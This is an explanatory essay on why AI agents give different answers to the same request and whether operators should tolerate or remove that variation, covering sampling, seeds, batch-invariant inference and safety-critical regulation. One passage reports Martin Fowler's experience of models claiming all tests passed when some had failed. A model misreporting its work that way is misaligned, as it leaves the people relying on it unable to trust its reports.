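# Non-determinism in AI agents: should machines be managed like variable staff or built as predictable tools?

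## What it means for a machine to give different answers to the same request

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the next action towards a goal, usually a call to a tool such as a database search or a payment system. Organisations have begun to use agents in their core business processes. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent. Unlike most business software, an agent may take different actions when given the same request twice, which troubles the people who run it. Computer scientists call such a program non-deterministic. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting conditions. Some people would manage the variation in agents much as organisations already manage variation among their staff, while others want agents to be predictable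 tools, like earlier software.

Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle refund requests. A passenger who missed her flight because she was in hospital writes to ask for her money back, though her ticket is of a kind the airline does not normally refund. To see how its new agent behaves, the airline gives it the same letter in ten separate runs. A run is one execution of the agent on one task. Eight runs approve the refund and two refuse it. As far as the airline can see, nothing changed between runs.

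The airline's payroll program, by contrast, is an instruction executor, which carries out steps its author fixed in advance: multiply the hours by the hourly rate, subtract the tax, print the payslip. Ten runs on one timesheet give ten identical payslips, and if one came out different, the engineers would look for a bug or a broken machine. That reflex is old. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra admits to "a considerable mental resistance" before he could take non-deterministic programs seriously. He had worked for years with hardware on which a program's failure to reproduce its behaviour was a strong sign of malfunction.

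The operator of the refund agent (the person or organisation that puts it to work) cannot infer a fault so quickly. An eight-to-two split can have several causes, some of which are part of how the model normally works.

### How a language model picks its words

Such an agent uses a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The pick is usually random but weighted toward likelier tokens, a method engineers call sampling.

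Suppose the agent is about to write the word that decides the passenger's case, and the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2. Sampling picks between them at random with those probabilities. Over many runs, about one in five will end in a refusal, and nothing in the letter will explain which runs do.

The temperature setting changes these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the figures 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06, so refusals fall from one run in five to about one in seventeen. At 2, the odds of a refund fall from four to one to about two to one. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and at exactly zero the software,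 by convention, always picks that token. Our passenger would then get her refund every time. A low temperature makes runs agree more often but does nothing to make them right, since she would be refused every time if the model had assigned 0.8 to "refuse" instead.

An operator who wants to keep the random draw and still repeat a run needs the seed, the number from which a computer normally calculates its random choices. The same seed gives the same sequence of choices. Cohere, which sells language models, advises customers testing software to send the same seed with each request. This should return the same tokens, but Cohere warns that model updates may invalidate a seed. Microsoft promises only a "best effort" for the seed setting in its own service and says that requests allowing longer outputs will generally repeat less consistently.

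Neither control is as strong as it sounds. Even at temperature zero, outputs can differ because of how the hardware and serving software carry out the arithmetic, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Providers have also been removing the controls. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the setting instead, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An airline that requested temperature zero for that model through OpenRouter would therefore get the default temperature and no error message. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting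 deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has marked its seed parameter as deprecated.

### How an early difference spreads

An agent calls a model in a loop. At each step, the model reads the request and everything the run has gathered so far, then writes either a final answer or a tool call. If it writes a tool call, the surrounding program executes it, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model. Huo and colleagues describe loops that continue for dozens or hundreds of steps. They call the record of a run's reasoning, tool calls and results a trajectory.

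In the refund case, one run might begin with the booking record, find the words "non-refundable fare", and draft a polite refusal. Another might begin with the airline's rules on medical emergencies and then look for the hospital's certificate. The two runs may have differed at first by only one token, in the name of the tool. After that, the model is working from different text in each run, so the probabilities for the next token also differ, and even a deterministic model would continue the two runs differently.

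Small chances of variation add up over a long task. Huo and colleagues note that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than forty steps. If each of forty steps had an independent 1% chance of leaving the usual path, about a third of runs would leave it at least once (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). The 1% figure is only an illustration, and real steps are hardly independent.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite work in which repeated runs diverged early but did not always reach different results. They argue that the first question should be which differences affect later processing, not whether two runs produced identical text. Variation may have no immediate effect when the agent only drafts a proposal for a clerk, but when the agent can issue a payment itself, a different token may determine whether the money is sent.

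### Chance, hidden conditions and open instructions

People use "non-deterministic" for at least three things, and an operator who mixes them up is likely to reach for the wrong remedy.

Chance here means the random draw in sampling. If chance alone explains why the refund results differ, the airline can fix the seed and all ten runs will give the same answer. The seed will determine whether that answer is approval or refusal.

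Hidden conditions are inputs that the user does not see. Server load is the least obvious of them. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch can alter the result for any request in it. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by Willison (2025), considers varying load the primary reason nearly all hosted models are non-deterministic. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, adds that providers may update a model silently or replace parts of the software that runs it. OpenAI has offered customers a "fingerprint" field to help them track such changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). An agent also has its own hidden conditions, such as notes in its memory from earlier runs or a web page edited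 since its last visit.

None of this requires randomness. Whether a machine counts as deterministic depends partly on what we count as its input. The payroll program also prints a different payslip after the tax table changes, but people still call it deterministic because they know the table is an input. The airline's web team may have replaced the page on medical refunds after the eighth run, and the new wording may have caused both refusals. In that case, a fixed seed would not have prevented the change in answers, and the airline would need a record of each run's inputs.

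It is hard to tell chance from hidden conditions after the fact. Huo and colleagues observe that developers may be unable to say whether a failed run came from a genuine defect, chance in sampling or something in the environment. *Belief-State Engine* took several precautions against this confusion. It ran the methods it was comparing on the same day with paired seeds, froze the model version where the provider allowed it, and used three sampling seeds for each episode. It then repeated the work on a model with open weights, which anybody can download and run, to remove the provider's influence.

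An open instruction, one that more than one output would satisfy, is another case. If the airline tells its agent to send a courteous reply, thousands of different replies would do. The request itself leaves room for different answers, before any machine acts on it.

### The older sense of the word

Computer scientists used "nondeterministic" in something like this last sense long before language models existed. In 1967 Robert Floyd proposed letting programmers write choice(t) to stand for any whole number from 1 to t, and having them label each place where the program can stop as a success or a failure. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) goes through one of his examples, the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. For each column, the program sets row := choice(8) and fails if another queen already attacks that square. The program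 doesn't specify which row to choose, so every solution to the puzzle is an equally acceptable result.

Floyd also gave a mechanical procedure for turning such a text into an ordinary program. HOPL's *FORTRAN-based non-deterministic language* reproduces a 1974 account by Jacques Cohen and Eileen Carton, in which the program tries row 8, then row 7 and so on down, and whenever it gets stuck it undoes its last moves and tries the next value. Because nothing is drawn at random, the program arrives at the rows 8, 4, 1, 3, 6, 2, 7, 5 every time, although 91 other arrangements would also satisfy the text. Black (2020) writes in *nondeterministic algorithm*, an entry in the dictionary of algorithms at NIST, the US standards agency, that a nondeterministic algorithm "is not random".

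In his 1975 paper, Dijkstra left choices open for another reason. He found that programs were simpler to derive and prove correct if the programmer did not have to settle questions that made no difference. One of his example programs finds the position of the largest value in a list. Given the list 3, 7, 7, 2, it may return the second place or the third, and Dijkstra comments that "each permissible final state is possible". He was content for the circumstances to determine whether someone later restricted the program to one answer, for efficiency or to avoid confusing the maintenance engineer.

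Floyd and Dijkstra differ on what makes a nondeterministic program correct, and the difference matters for agents. Floyd required only that some sequence of choices succeed, whereas Dijkstra required every possible sequence to end acceptably. The computer scientist Jayadev Misra at first thought Dijkstra's requirement "complete madness" because it added to the burden on programmers who were already struggling. He later accepted it, and his *Demonic Nondeterminacy* (2003) argues that the designer's task is to ensure that all possible outcomes meet the specification, especially when some of the choices are outside the programmer's control.

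An airline that buys its model from a provider is in that situation. Floyd's rule suits a search, where somebody can discard the failures, but not a passenger, who gets only one run. Under Dijkstra's rule, the two refusals must be as acceptable as the eight approvals, and whether they are depends on the airline's policy. If staff "may" refund a ticket in cases of hardship, both answers comply, though a passenger who was refused would have reason to complain if she learned of the eight approvals. If a hospital certificate entitles the passenger to a refund, the two refusals are errors, whatever caused them.

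An open instruction also does not produce variation by itself. A deterministic agent working under the "may" policy would settle the case the same way ten times in a row, as the queens program does. The policy allows different results, but only chance or a hidden condition can make the runs differ. The airline therefore has to find out what caused the difference and, separately, whether its policy permitted both results.

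There are four main positions on what the airline should do next. Some would have it expect runs to disagree sometimes, as two clerks might, and manage this with the checks and appeals that organisations already use for people. Others hold that the same letter should get the same answer and that engineers can go a long way towards ensuring this, a goal that LMSYS pursues in its serving software. A third position, which Mandl and colleagues work out in detail, is to let the agent vary while it reads and drafts, but have a fixed check decide whether any result takes effect. Critics of the comparison with staff reply that a clerk can learn from a bad refusal and be held responsible for it in ways that a program cannot, so methods that work on people may fail on agents.

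## The case for accepting variation, as organisations accept it in people

The people who would have the airline live with some disagreement between runs are mostly engineers who build agents or use them to write software. They seldom set their reasoning out in full, but most of it fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents are useful for work whose steps nobody can write down in advance.
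2. Such work usually has many acceptable outputs, and many acceptable ways of reaching them.
3. People who do this work also vary.
4. Organisations still get dependable results from people, by checking what they produce instead of dictating each step.
5. Operators should therefore judge an agent by its results and stop demanding identical outputs.

Philipp Schmid, who works on agents at Google DeepMind, comes closest to stating the whole argument. In *Why (Senior) Engineers Struggle to Build AI Agents*, Schmid (2025) likens the traditional programmer to a traffic controller, who owns the roads and the lights, and the agent builder to a dispatcher, who instructs a driver but cannot be sure of the route. In one example, a customer writes to cancel a subscription, but the agent offers her half price and she decides to stay. In a talk with the same title, Schmid (2026) says a conventional support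 system would label her request as a cancellation at the start and keep following the cancellation procedure after she had changed her mind. A programmer could add a branch for the half-price offer, then another for the customer who holds out for more, but there would always be more cases to add. In Schmid's view, forcing an agent to behave deterministically defeats the purpose of using one.

Engineers at Anthropic give the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. An agent might acceptably call a weather service, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. Schmid argues that because a request to summarise an email has endless valid answers, comparing the output with one expected text is pointless. The developer should instead run the agent many times and count how often it does well. He thinks an agent that succeeds in 45 out of 50 runs, with a good quality score,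 can be ready for customers. In the talk, he calls an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts too flaky to release, and he names no percentage that would suit every product.

Fifty runs is a small sample, though. With 45 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%. At those rates, an airline with a thousand hospital cases a year would mishandle between about 40 and 210 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those passengers next, which the success rate doesn't measure.

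*The Determinism Trap*, by Traversal, makes the most explicit comparison with people. It replies to the investor Mark Cuban, who complained that companies still cannot make sure everyone gets the same answer to the same question from AI. Traversal sells AI software to companies, so it has a commercial interest in calming this worry. It argues that two engineers investigating the same computer system failure will look at different data, take different paths and write different summaries, and that their colleagues call this judgement rather than unreliability. Procedural work, such as parsing a date or enforcing a data format, has known inputs and an output somebody can specify, so Traversal assigns it to ordinary software. It assigns work that calls for judgement, such as investigating an incident or summarising a document, to language models.

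Traversal also doubts that identical answers would help Cuban much, because real requests are almost never identical. People are bothered that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Two passengers with the same hospital certificate will write different letters, and even a perfectly deterministic agent might refund one and refuse the other. This is a good argument against treating repeatability as the goal, but it doesn't weaken Cuban's complaint, since passengers whose cases differ only in wording also have reason to expect the same decision.

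### What other engineers expect of their materials

Martin Fowler, chief scientist at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but a stored prompt doesn't guarantee the same result each time. duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes him as saying that programmers have moved to more abstract ways of giving instructions before, but this time they are also "moving sideways into non-determinism".

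Engineers in other fields already plan for variation. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, points out that structural engineers build in tolerance for factors they cannot measure, and that process engineers expect the people who carry out a task to be forgetful or careless at times. Software engineering was the exception because its machines were deterministic. A commenter quoted by Willison says that an inability to deal with probabilistic components would disqualify a person from many kinds of engineering. On a production line, the commenter says, a huge part of the job is to detect human errors, make them rarer and limit the damage. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, adds that computers already contain many unpredictable parts. Programmers cannot predict exactly when a program will clear out unused memory, or in what order parallel tasks will run,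 yet they have long built dependable software on top of both.

These comparisons hold only if the operator knows how much an agent's results vary and can allow for it. In an interview for The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, Fowler says that his wife, a structural engineer, mostly knows the properties of wood, concrete and steel, and adds a margin to what the mathematics requires so that the structure will survive the worst case. He asks what the equivalent tolerances are for language models but gives no figure. He expects some serious failures, particularly in security, because people have left too little margin. An operator who has seen an agent succeed once cannot calculate a margin. Fowler advises anybody who wants a number from a model to ask at least three times to get a sense of the spread, and not to ask at all if an ordinary program can calculate it.

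He also only partly accepts the comparison with staff. He sees some sense in comparing a model to a junior colleague, but models have reported to him that all the tests passed when some had failed, and he wonders how long a junior engineer could do that before HR intervened. His case for tolerances does not depend on the comparison, since concrete also varies and is not managed like an employee.

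### Programs that can decline a request

The idea that an agent should not simply obey its caller is older than language models. It developed in contrast to object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects, each with its own data and procedures. When one part of the program calls an object's procedure, the procedure runs. Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) proposed a special kind of object whose state the programmer describes in terms such as beliefs, capabilities and commitments. These objects would send each other requests, offers, promises and refusals.

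Shoham imagines a welding robot called Calvin in a car factory. Calvin has promised to weld ten car bodies for Alfred, who handles regular orders. Alfred's colleague Brenda asks Calvin to paint a car, and it refuses because it does not know how. Later she asks it to weld four more special-order cars, and it refuses again because it still owes Alfred six. She gets two of her cars welded only after the plant's coordinating program overrules the promise to Alfred.

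He also wrote a working example, an airline booking agent. When a customer asks for a boarding pass, the agent commits itself to issuing one if its records show a free seat on the flight and no other pass due to the same passenger at that time, and it then lowers the seat count by one. Otherwise it makes no commitment. Two customers who send the same request for the last seat will therefore get different results, although the program contains nothing random. In this simple version, the second customer has to ask whether the booking went through, and the program doesn't explain why it didn't.

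Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, gave a looser definition. An agent works without direct intervention, has some control over its own actions and internal state, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. In a later chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge distinguished agents from objects by who decides whether to act, and passed on a slogan he had heard: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The caller decides whether an object's procedure runs, while an agent that receives a request decides for itself whether to carry it out.

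These writers used a payroll program as their standard example of software that is not an agent. Wooldridge thinks an obedient, unimaginative servant is entirely acceptable for payroll. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because a payslip does not normally change what the program reads next, and because the program runs once and stops. The airline's refund agent meets it because whatever the agent looks up becomes part of the text it uses to choose its next step. Franklin and Graesser acknowledge that a thermostat also meets it, so something can be an agent in their sense and still behave the same way every time.

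Wooldridge's mathematics shows how a deterministic agent can still look non-deterministic from outside. He models an agent as a function

action : S* → A

where S* is the set of all sequences of states the environment might have gone through and A is the set of actions open to the agent. A function has one output for each input, so the same history always leads to the same action. He puts the non-determinism in the environment instead:

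env : S × A → ℘(S)

This takes the current state and an action and gives a set of states, any of which might come next.

To the customer, the booking agent is part of the environment. Her request r might follow a history of earlier bookings h₁, which leaves a seat free, or h₂, which does not. action(h₁, r) is "confirm" and action(h₂, r) is "decline". She knows r but not the history, so she can predict only the set {confirm, decline}, which is how Wooldridge represents a non-deterministic environment. He repeats an observation by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, that a sufficiently complex environment may as well be non-deterministic even if it is deterministic.

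ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001) calls non-deterministic behaviour a fundamental characteristic of agent-based thinking. It explains that programmers normally treat an object that says "No" as an error, but an agent that does so may be working properly. It describes paint booths at General Motors that bid for the next vehicle. A booth bids more if it is already spraying the right colour. People find it hard to predict which booth will paint which truck, but someone who knew every booth's colour, workload and bidding rule could presumably work it out, so the behaviour may only appear non-deterministic.

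This history supports part of the modern argument, because a caller who sees only the request should not assume that every unexpected response is a fault. But the ten refund runs are a different case if their outcomes differed only by chance. Shoham's airline could tell a disappointed customer that the flight was full, but if the refund refusals came from the random draw, there is no comparable fact to give the passenger. The older writers wanted agents that respond to circumstances, and that does not justify an agent that makes different decisions when the circumstances are the same.

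They were also careful about how far to take human vocabulary. Shoham notes that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but nobody does because we understand switches well enough without attributing beliefs to them. Wooldridge and Jennings recommend such language for systems so complex that a mechanical explanation is impractical. The airline's language model may be such a system, in which case it may be useful to think that "two clerks might disagree". Once the airline discovers that somebody replaced the page on medical refunds after the eighth run, the mechanical explanation is better, and comparing the model to clerks would only distract from fixing the page.

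### How much the premises establish

Some advocates claim more than the premises support. *Beyond Predictability*, from another vendor, Fiddler AI, calls unpredictability "a feature, not a bug", though it goes on to recommend layers of safeguards. The premises show at most that variation is tolerable in some kinds of work. A structural engineer tolerates variation in concrete but would take a more uniform mix at the same price. Organisations accept differences between clerks partly because they cannot remove them, and researchers who study noise, the unwanted variation in human judgements of the same case, regard it as harmful. If an operator can make a program more consistent at little expense, the comparison with people gives no reason not to. Randomness may be useful for other purposes, but that needs a separate argument.

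A task can require judgement and still have only one right answer. Traversal's own list of judgement work includes sorting alerts from computer systems. If one run wakes the engineer on duty and another files the same alert as harmless, they can't both be right, though it may take real skill to say which one is. In a refund request, reading the hospital certificate takes judgement, the reply can be worded in many ways, and the decision may have only one right answer. The airline therefore has to decide how much variation to allow for each output separately, rather than for the task as a whole.

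If a policy leaves hardship refunds to staff discretion, a reviewer who grades the ten runs one at a time will pass them all. The unfairness appears only when someone compares an approval with a refusal. Schmid's two measures, a success rate and a quality score, would not reveal it. An operator who wants to judge by results therefore has to compare results across similar cases as well as grade each one.

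The premise about checking outcomes also depends heavily on the field its advocates work in. Haldar says that programming has the advantage of a quick and clear test, which is to run the generated code and see whether it does what it should. The airline has no such test. A wrongly refused passenger may give up, and then nothing later reveals the mistake. A clerk would have to reread the file to check the decision properly, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The argument is strongest where checking a result takes much less work than producing it, as it does for a good deal of software.

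### The reply: variation in means, not in results

Supporters of this position answer most of this by saying that they never meant to defend opposite decisions. The software engineer Steven Sklar explains this in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, October 2026). Non-determinism had been one of his fundamental objections to writing software with language models, because he was treating a model's output as if it were code. He now thinks of the model as an actor in the system and of code as something it produces. The result has to be exact, but there are endless ways to write a program that gives it, and human developers have always chosen different ones. Schmid's talk makes the same distinction between the result and the way of reaching it, using the example of a traveller who has to get from Germany to London and may fly, take the train or drive through the tunnel.

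On this reading, the eight-to-two split is a difference in results, and advocates of agents can object to it as readily as critics do.

Sklar also sets some limits on how agents do their work. He wants engineers to have agents write small deterministic programs, which the agents then call for any operation that must give the same result every time. Traversal argues for something similar. It criticises the way agents often write a script, run it once and throw it away, so the model has to work out the same procedure again the next time. Both would turn repeated work into lasting software and leave the model the work that still needs judgement.

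The reply saves the argument, but the operator must then distinguish means from results, which can be hard. The user who asks about an umbrella gets an answer in one run and a question in another, and she may not regard these as the same result. Schmid's imaginary driver might take the pavement because it "seemed faster", and would still arrive. Schmid advises developers to check intermediate steps, such as whether the agent searched the company's knowledge base before answering, which is a requirement on the means. He also supposes that a run might take five minutes and cost fifty cents, and whoever pays will care if another run reaches the same answer at ten times the cost.

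The airline could let the refund agent vary the order in which it reads the booking record and the medical rules, and the wording of its reply. The decision and the sum paid would have to be the same every time for the same case. The airline might also want to forbid certain steps, such as looking up how often the passenger has complained before, even when the agent reaches the right refund.

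## The case for removing variation

An airline that wants the same decision every time for the same case could try to make its agent repeatable. Most people who argue for this are engineers who build the software that runs models. They hold that much of the variation is an accident of how computers do arithmetic, and that it does nothing for the passenger and makes a faulty agent much harder to repair. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) acknowledges the temptation to ignore small numerical differences in systems that are probabilistic anyway, but rejects this as "defeatism".

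### What repeatability is good for

Suppose one of the refused passengers complains, and an engineer gives her letter to the agent again to see what went wrong. He tries twice, and the agent approves the refund both times. A repeatable agent would have refused again, and he could then have deleted one sentence of the letter at a time until the answer changed. With an agent that varies by chance, he has to test each shortened letter many times, because the same letter can get different answers.

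Checking a repair takes just as much work. One run is enough if the agent is repeatable, but if it wrongly refuses in one run out of five, the engineer needs 14 approvals in a row before he can be fairly sure that his repair did anything, since an unrepaired agent would produce such a streak about 4% of the time (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). For a fault that appears in one run out of a hundred, he needs 299 correct runs in a row. At Schmid's imagined five minutes and fifty cents a run, those 299 runs would take about 25 hours and cost about $150 for a single letter.

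In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) mention bugs in the serving software that appear only when certain requests share a batch. They also say that output must be identical to the last bit for safety audits and for regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work.

A log of what the agent read and did would be enough to settle many disputes, but an outside auditor has to take the airline's word that the log is genuine. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so auditors can only check that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs. The idea comes from free software, where outsiders rebuild a program from its published source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the copy that users download. If somebody has tampered with that copy, the two will not match.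 Hatta is mainly concerned with how companies train models, but an auditor could apply the same check to a refused refund. Given the same model, machine and inputs, a deterministic agent will refuse again. If it approves the refund instead, the airline's record is incomplete or false.

### Reactors and aircraft

Industries in which a software error can kill people asked for determinism long before language models existed. A safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that engineers design a reactor's safety systems so that a given sequence of inputs "will always produce the same outputs and response times". It suggests allocating the computer's resources at the design stage and putting a fixed limit on how often a loop may repeat, which an AI agent's loop lacks unless somebody adds one.

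Deterministic behaviour is one of the regulatory requirements that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check in digital safety systems. A draft of the NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015) lists non-deterministic computation among the risky design practices that applicants should avoid. Applicants who use it anyway should explain how they will control the risk.

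These texts are less strict than they sound. The IAEA uses the word "should", and the NRC's draft allows applicants not to comply if they can justify an alternative. The meaning of "deterministic" also varies. NRC (2016) applies it to a system whose delay between stimulus and response has a guaranteed minimum and maximum, which covers the timing of the response but not its content. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, covers both by defining it as a predictable outcome, within a specific period of time, with repeatability.

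Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, engineers specify in advance what a program must do and then verify it with deterministic tests. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts this standard as one way, though not the only way, to show that aircraft software meets the regulations. Programs that learn their behaviour from data are poorly suited to this process. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed separate specifications for trustworthy AI.

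For people, by contrast, the IAEA accepts that a plant may rely on an operator alone to start a safety action, but only if the operator will have clear information, written procedures, training and enough time to decide. For new plants, it advises a design in which nobody has to act during the first 30 minutes of an accident. Reactor designers don't expect people to be repeatable, so they give operators time and procedures, and assign urgent decisions to repeatable machines. An airline doesn't need to be as strict, because it can reverse a wrong refusal the next day. Still, the nuclear industry manages its variable staff differently from its predictable tools.

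The IAEA warns that a change in processing load can alter the response time of a badly designed system. Language models have a similar problem, because a change in server load can alter the answer a model gives.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

The explanation for the variation that remains at temperature zero begins with rounding. Computers do most of a model's arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With room for three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Since every addition may round in this way, the order of the additions can affect the total, and (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case:

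(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 10^20 − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1 + 0 = 0.1

In the first line, the exact sum inside the brackets needs 22 digits. The usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept. The engineers also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

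Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same total, so rounding alone does not make a program's output vary. Some operations on graphics chips add up results from many small processors, or cores, in whatever order they finish. Many people blame this for the variation in language models, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it does not explain it. The calculation that produces a model's next token normally contains no such operations, and when the lab's engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result each time.

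The order of addition depends on the size of the batch in which the server processes a request, which in turn depends on how many other customers are waiting. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself, adding the numbers from first to last. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial results.

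One core that adds 0.1, 10^20, −10^20 and 0.1 from left to right gets 0.1 because of rounding. If two cores add one pair each, they get 10^20 and −10^20, which sum to 0. The correct answer is 0.2. The differences inside a real model are usually far smaller in proportion, but every token's score comes from a long chain of such sums. Mostly this has no effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next. When two tokens are almost level, a rounding difference can change which ranks first, and the model then continues a different text.

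Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 texts, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers changed the server's arithmetic to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property they call batch invariance, all 1,000 texts were identical.

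Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions of an answer were typically identical for hundreds of tokens, but hardly matched after the first difference.

Rounding errors affect the refund agent's decision indirectly. A model that gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2 will not change its choice because of a rounding error. But an earlier choice may be much closer, such as whether to open the booking record or the medical rules first, and the agent may then reach the decision with different text in its context. The claim that variation is an accident is right at temperature zero or with a fixed seed, but at ordinary settings much of the variation comes from random sampling, which somebody chose to use.

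A repeatable server can still sample tokens randomly. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang, the serving software from LMSYS, calculates each random draw from the seed, so that the same input and seed always produce the same token.

### What the repair costs

Batch invariance slows a server down because it rules out shortcuts that suit one batch size and not another. The hardest part to make batch-invariant was attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Ordinary software might cut 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number, so that 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. To measure the slowdown, its engineers timed 1,000 short answers from a much smaller Qwen model on a single chip. The ordinary software took 26 seconds. Their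 first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, though they had not tried hard to make their software fast.

When one request needs a deterministic answer, every request in the batch slows down. Gond and colleagues ran ten requests together on SGLang and measured 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer, the total fell to 415 because the whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, including the ten requests that didn't need it.

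LLM-42 makes output repeatable by generating tokens first and checking them afterwards. For a request that needs determinism, the server drafts a few dozen tokens the usual fast way, then recomputes them together in a pass of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the first of three drafted tokens matches the recomputed one but the second doesn't, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the recomputed token, discards the third and continues from there. It also overwrites the intermediate results stored during drafting, because rounding differences in them could affect later tokens. The customer receives tokens only after this check, and requests that don't need determinism skip it.

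When one of eleven requests required determinism, the server produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of its ordinary speed. Checking the draft is fast because a model can process many existing tokens at once much faster than it can write new ones one at a time. The draft is also usually right, and more than half of the requests in one trial needed no correction. In tests where every request required determinism, the server had to redo at most 11% of its tokens.

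This considerably weakens the objection from cost, at least for an operator who needs only some answers to be repeatable. The airline could request determinism when the agent decides a case but not when it words the reply. Gond and colleagues think creative work benefits from variety, and their system leaves determinism off unless the customer requests it. They observe that people still use deterministic modes largely for debugging and verification, and seldom to serve customers.

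### What counts as deterministic

Batch size is only one of the things that change between two runs of the same request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that a server may also process a long prompt whole or in pieces, and may reuse stored results from an earlier request with the same opening or recompute them. Agents are especially exposed to these differences because the text a model writes in one step becomes part of its input in the next.

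Qin and colleagues wrote a definition that covers all these cases. Fix a configuration W, which includes the model, the number format, the software and the machine. For each position in an answer, the server produces a pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the exact bits of the model's scores for all possible tokens and y is the token it picks. Let T₁ and T₂ be any two executions under W, and let r₁ and r₂ be requests in them with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, which includes the seed. Write view(r, T) for the list of pairs that request r receives during T. The system is deterministic if, in every such case,

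view(r₁, T₁) ≼ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≼ view(r₁, T₁)

where ≼ means "is the beginning of, or equal to". One list may be longer because one execution got further, but as far as both go, they have to agree in every bit. This is stricter than asking for identical text, since the scores must match even where the same token would have won anyway.

The team compared scores from SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, each in its ordinary mode and in a mode meant to make output repeatable. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's repeatable mode passed every comparison. SGLang's also passed them all when it used the FA3 implementation of attention, but with the Triton implementation, only 3 of 384 comparisons matched when the model processed text it had generated earlier. With Gemma 3 4B, every repeatable mode had mismatches in every category. The table shows the number of matching comparisons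 for Gemma 3 4B.

| Serving software | Batch changed (of 296) | Prompt read in pieces (of 90) | Text written, then read (of 384) | Stored results reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, repeatable, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, repeatable, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, repeatable, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
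| SGLang, repeatable, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

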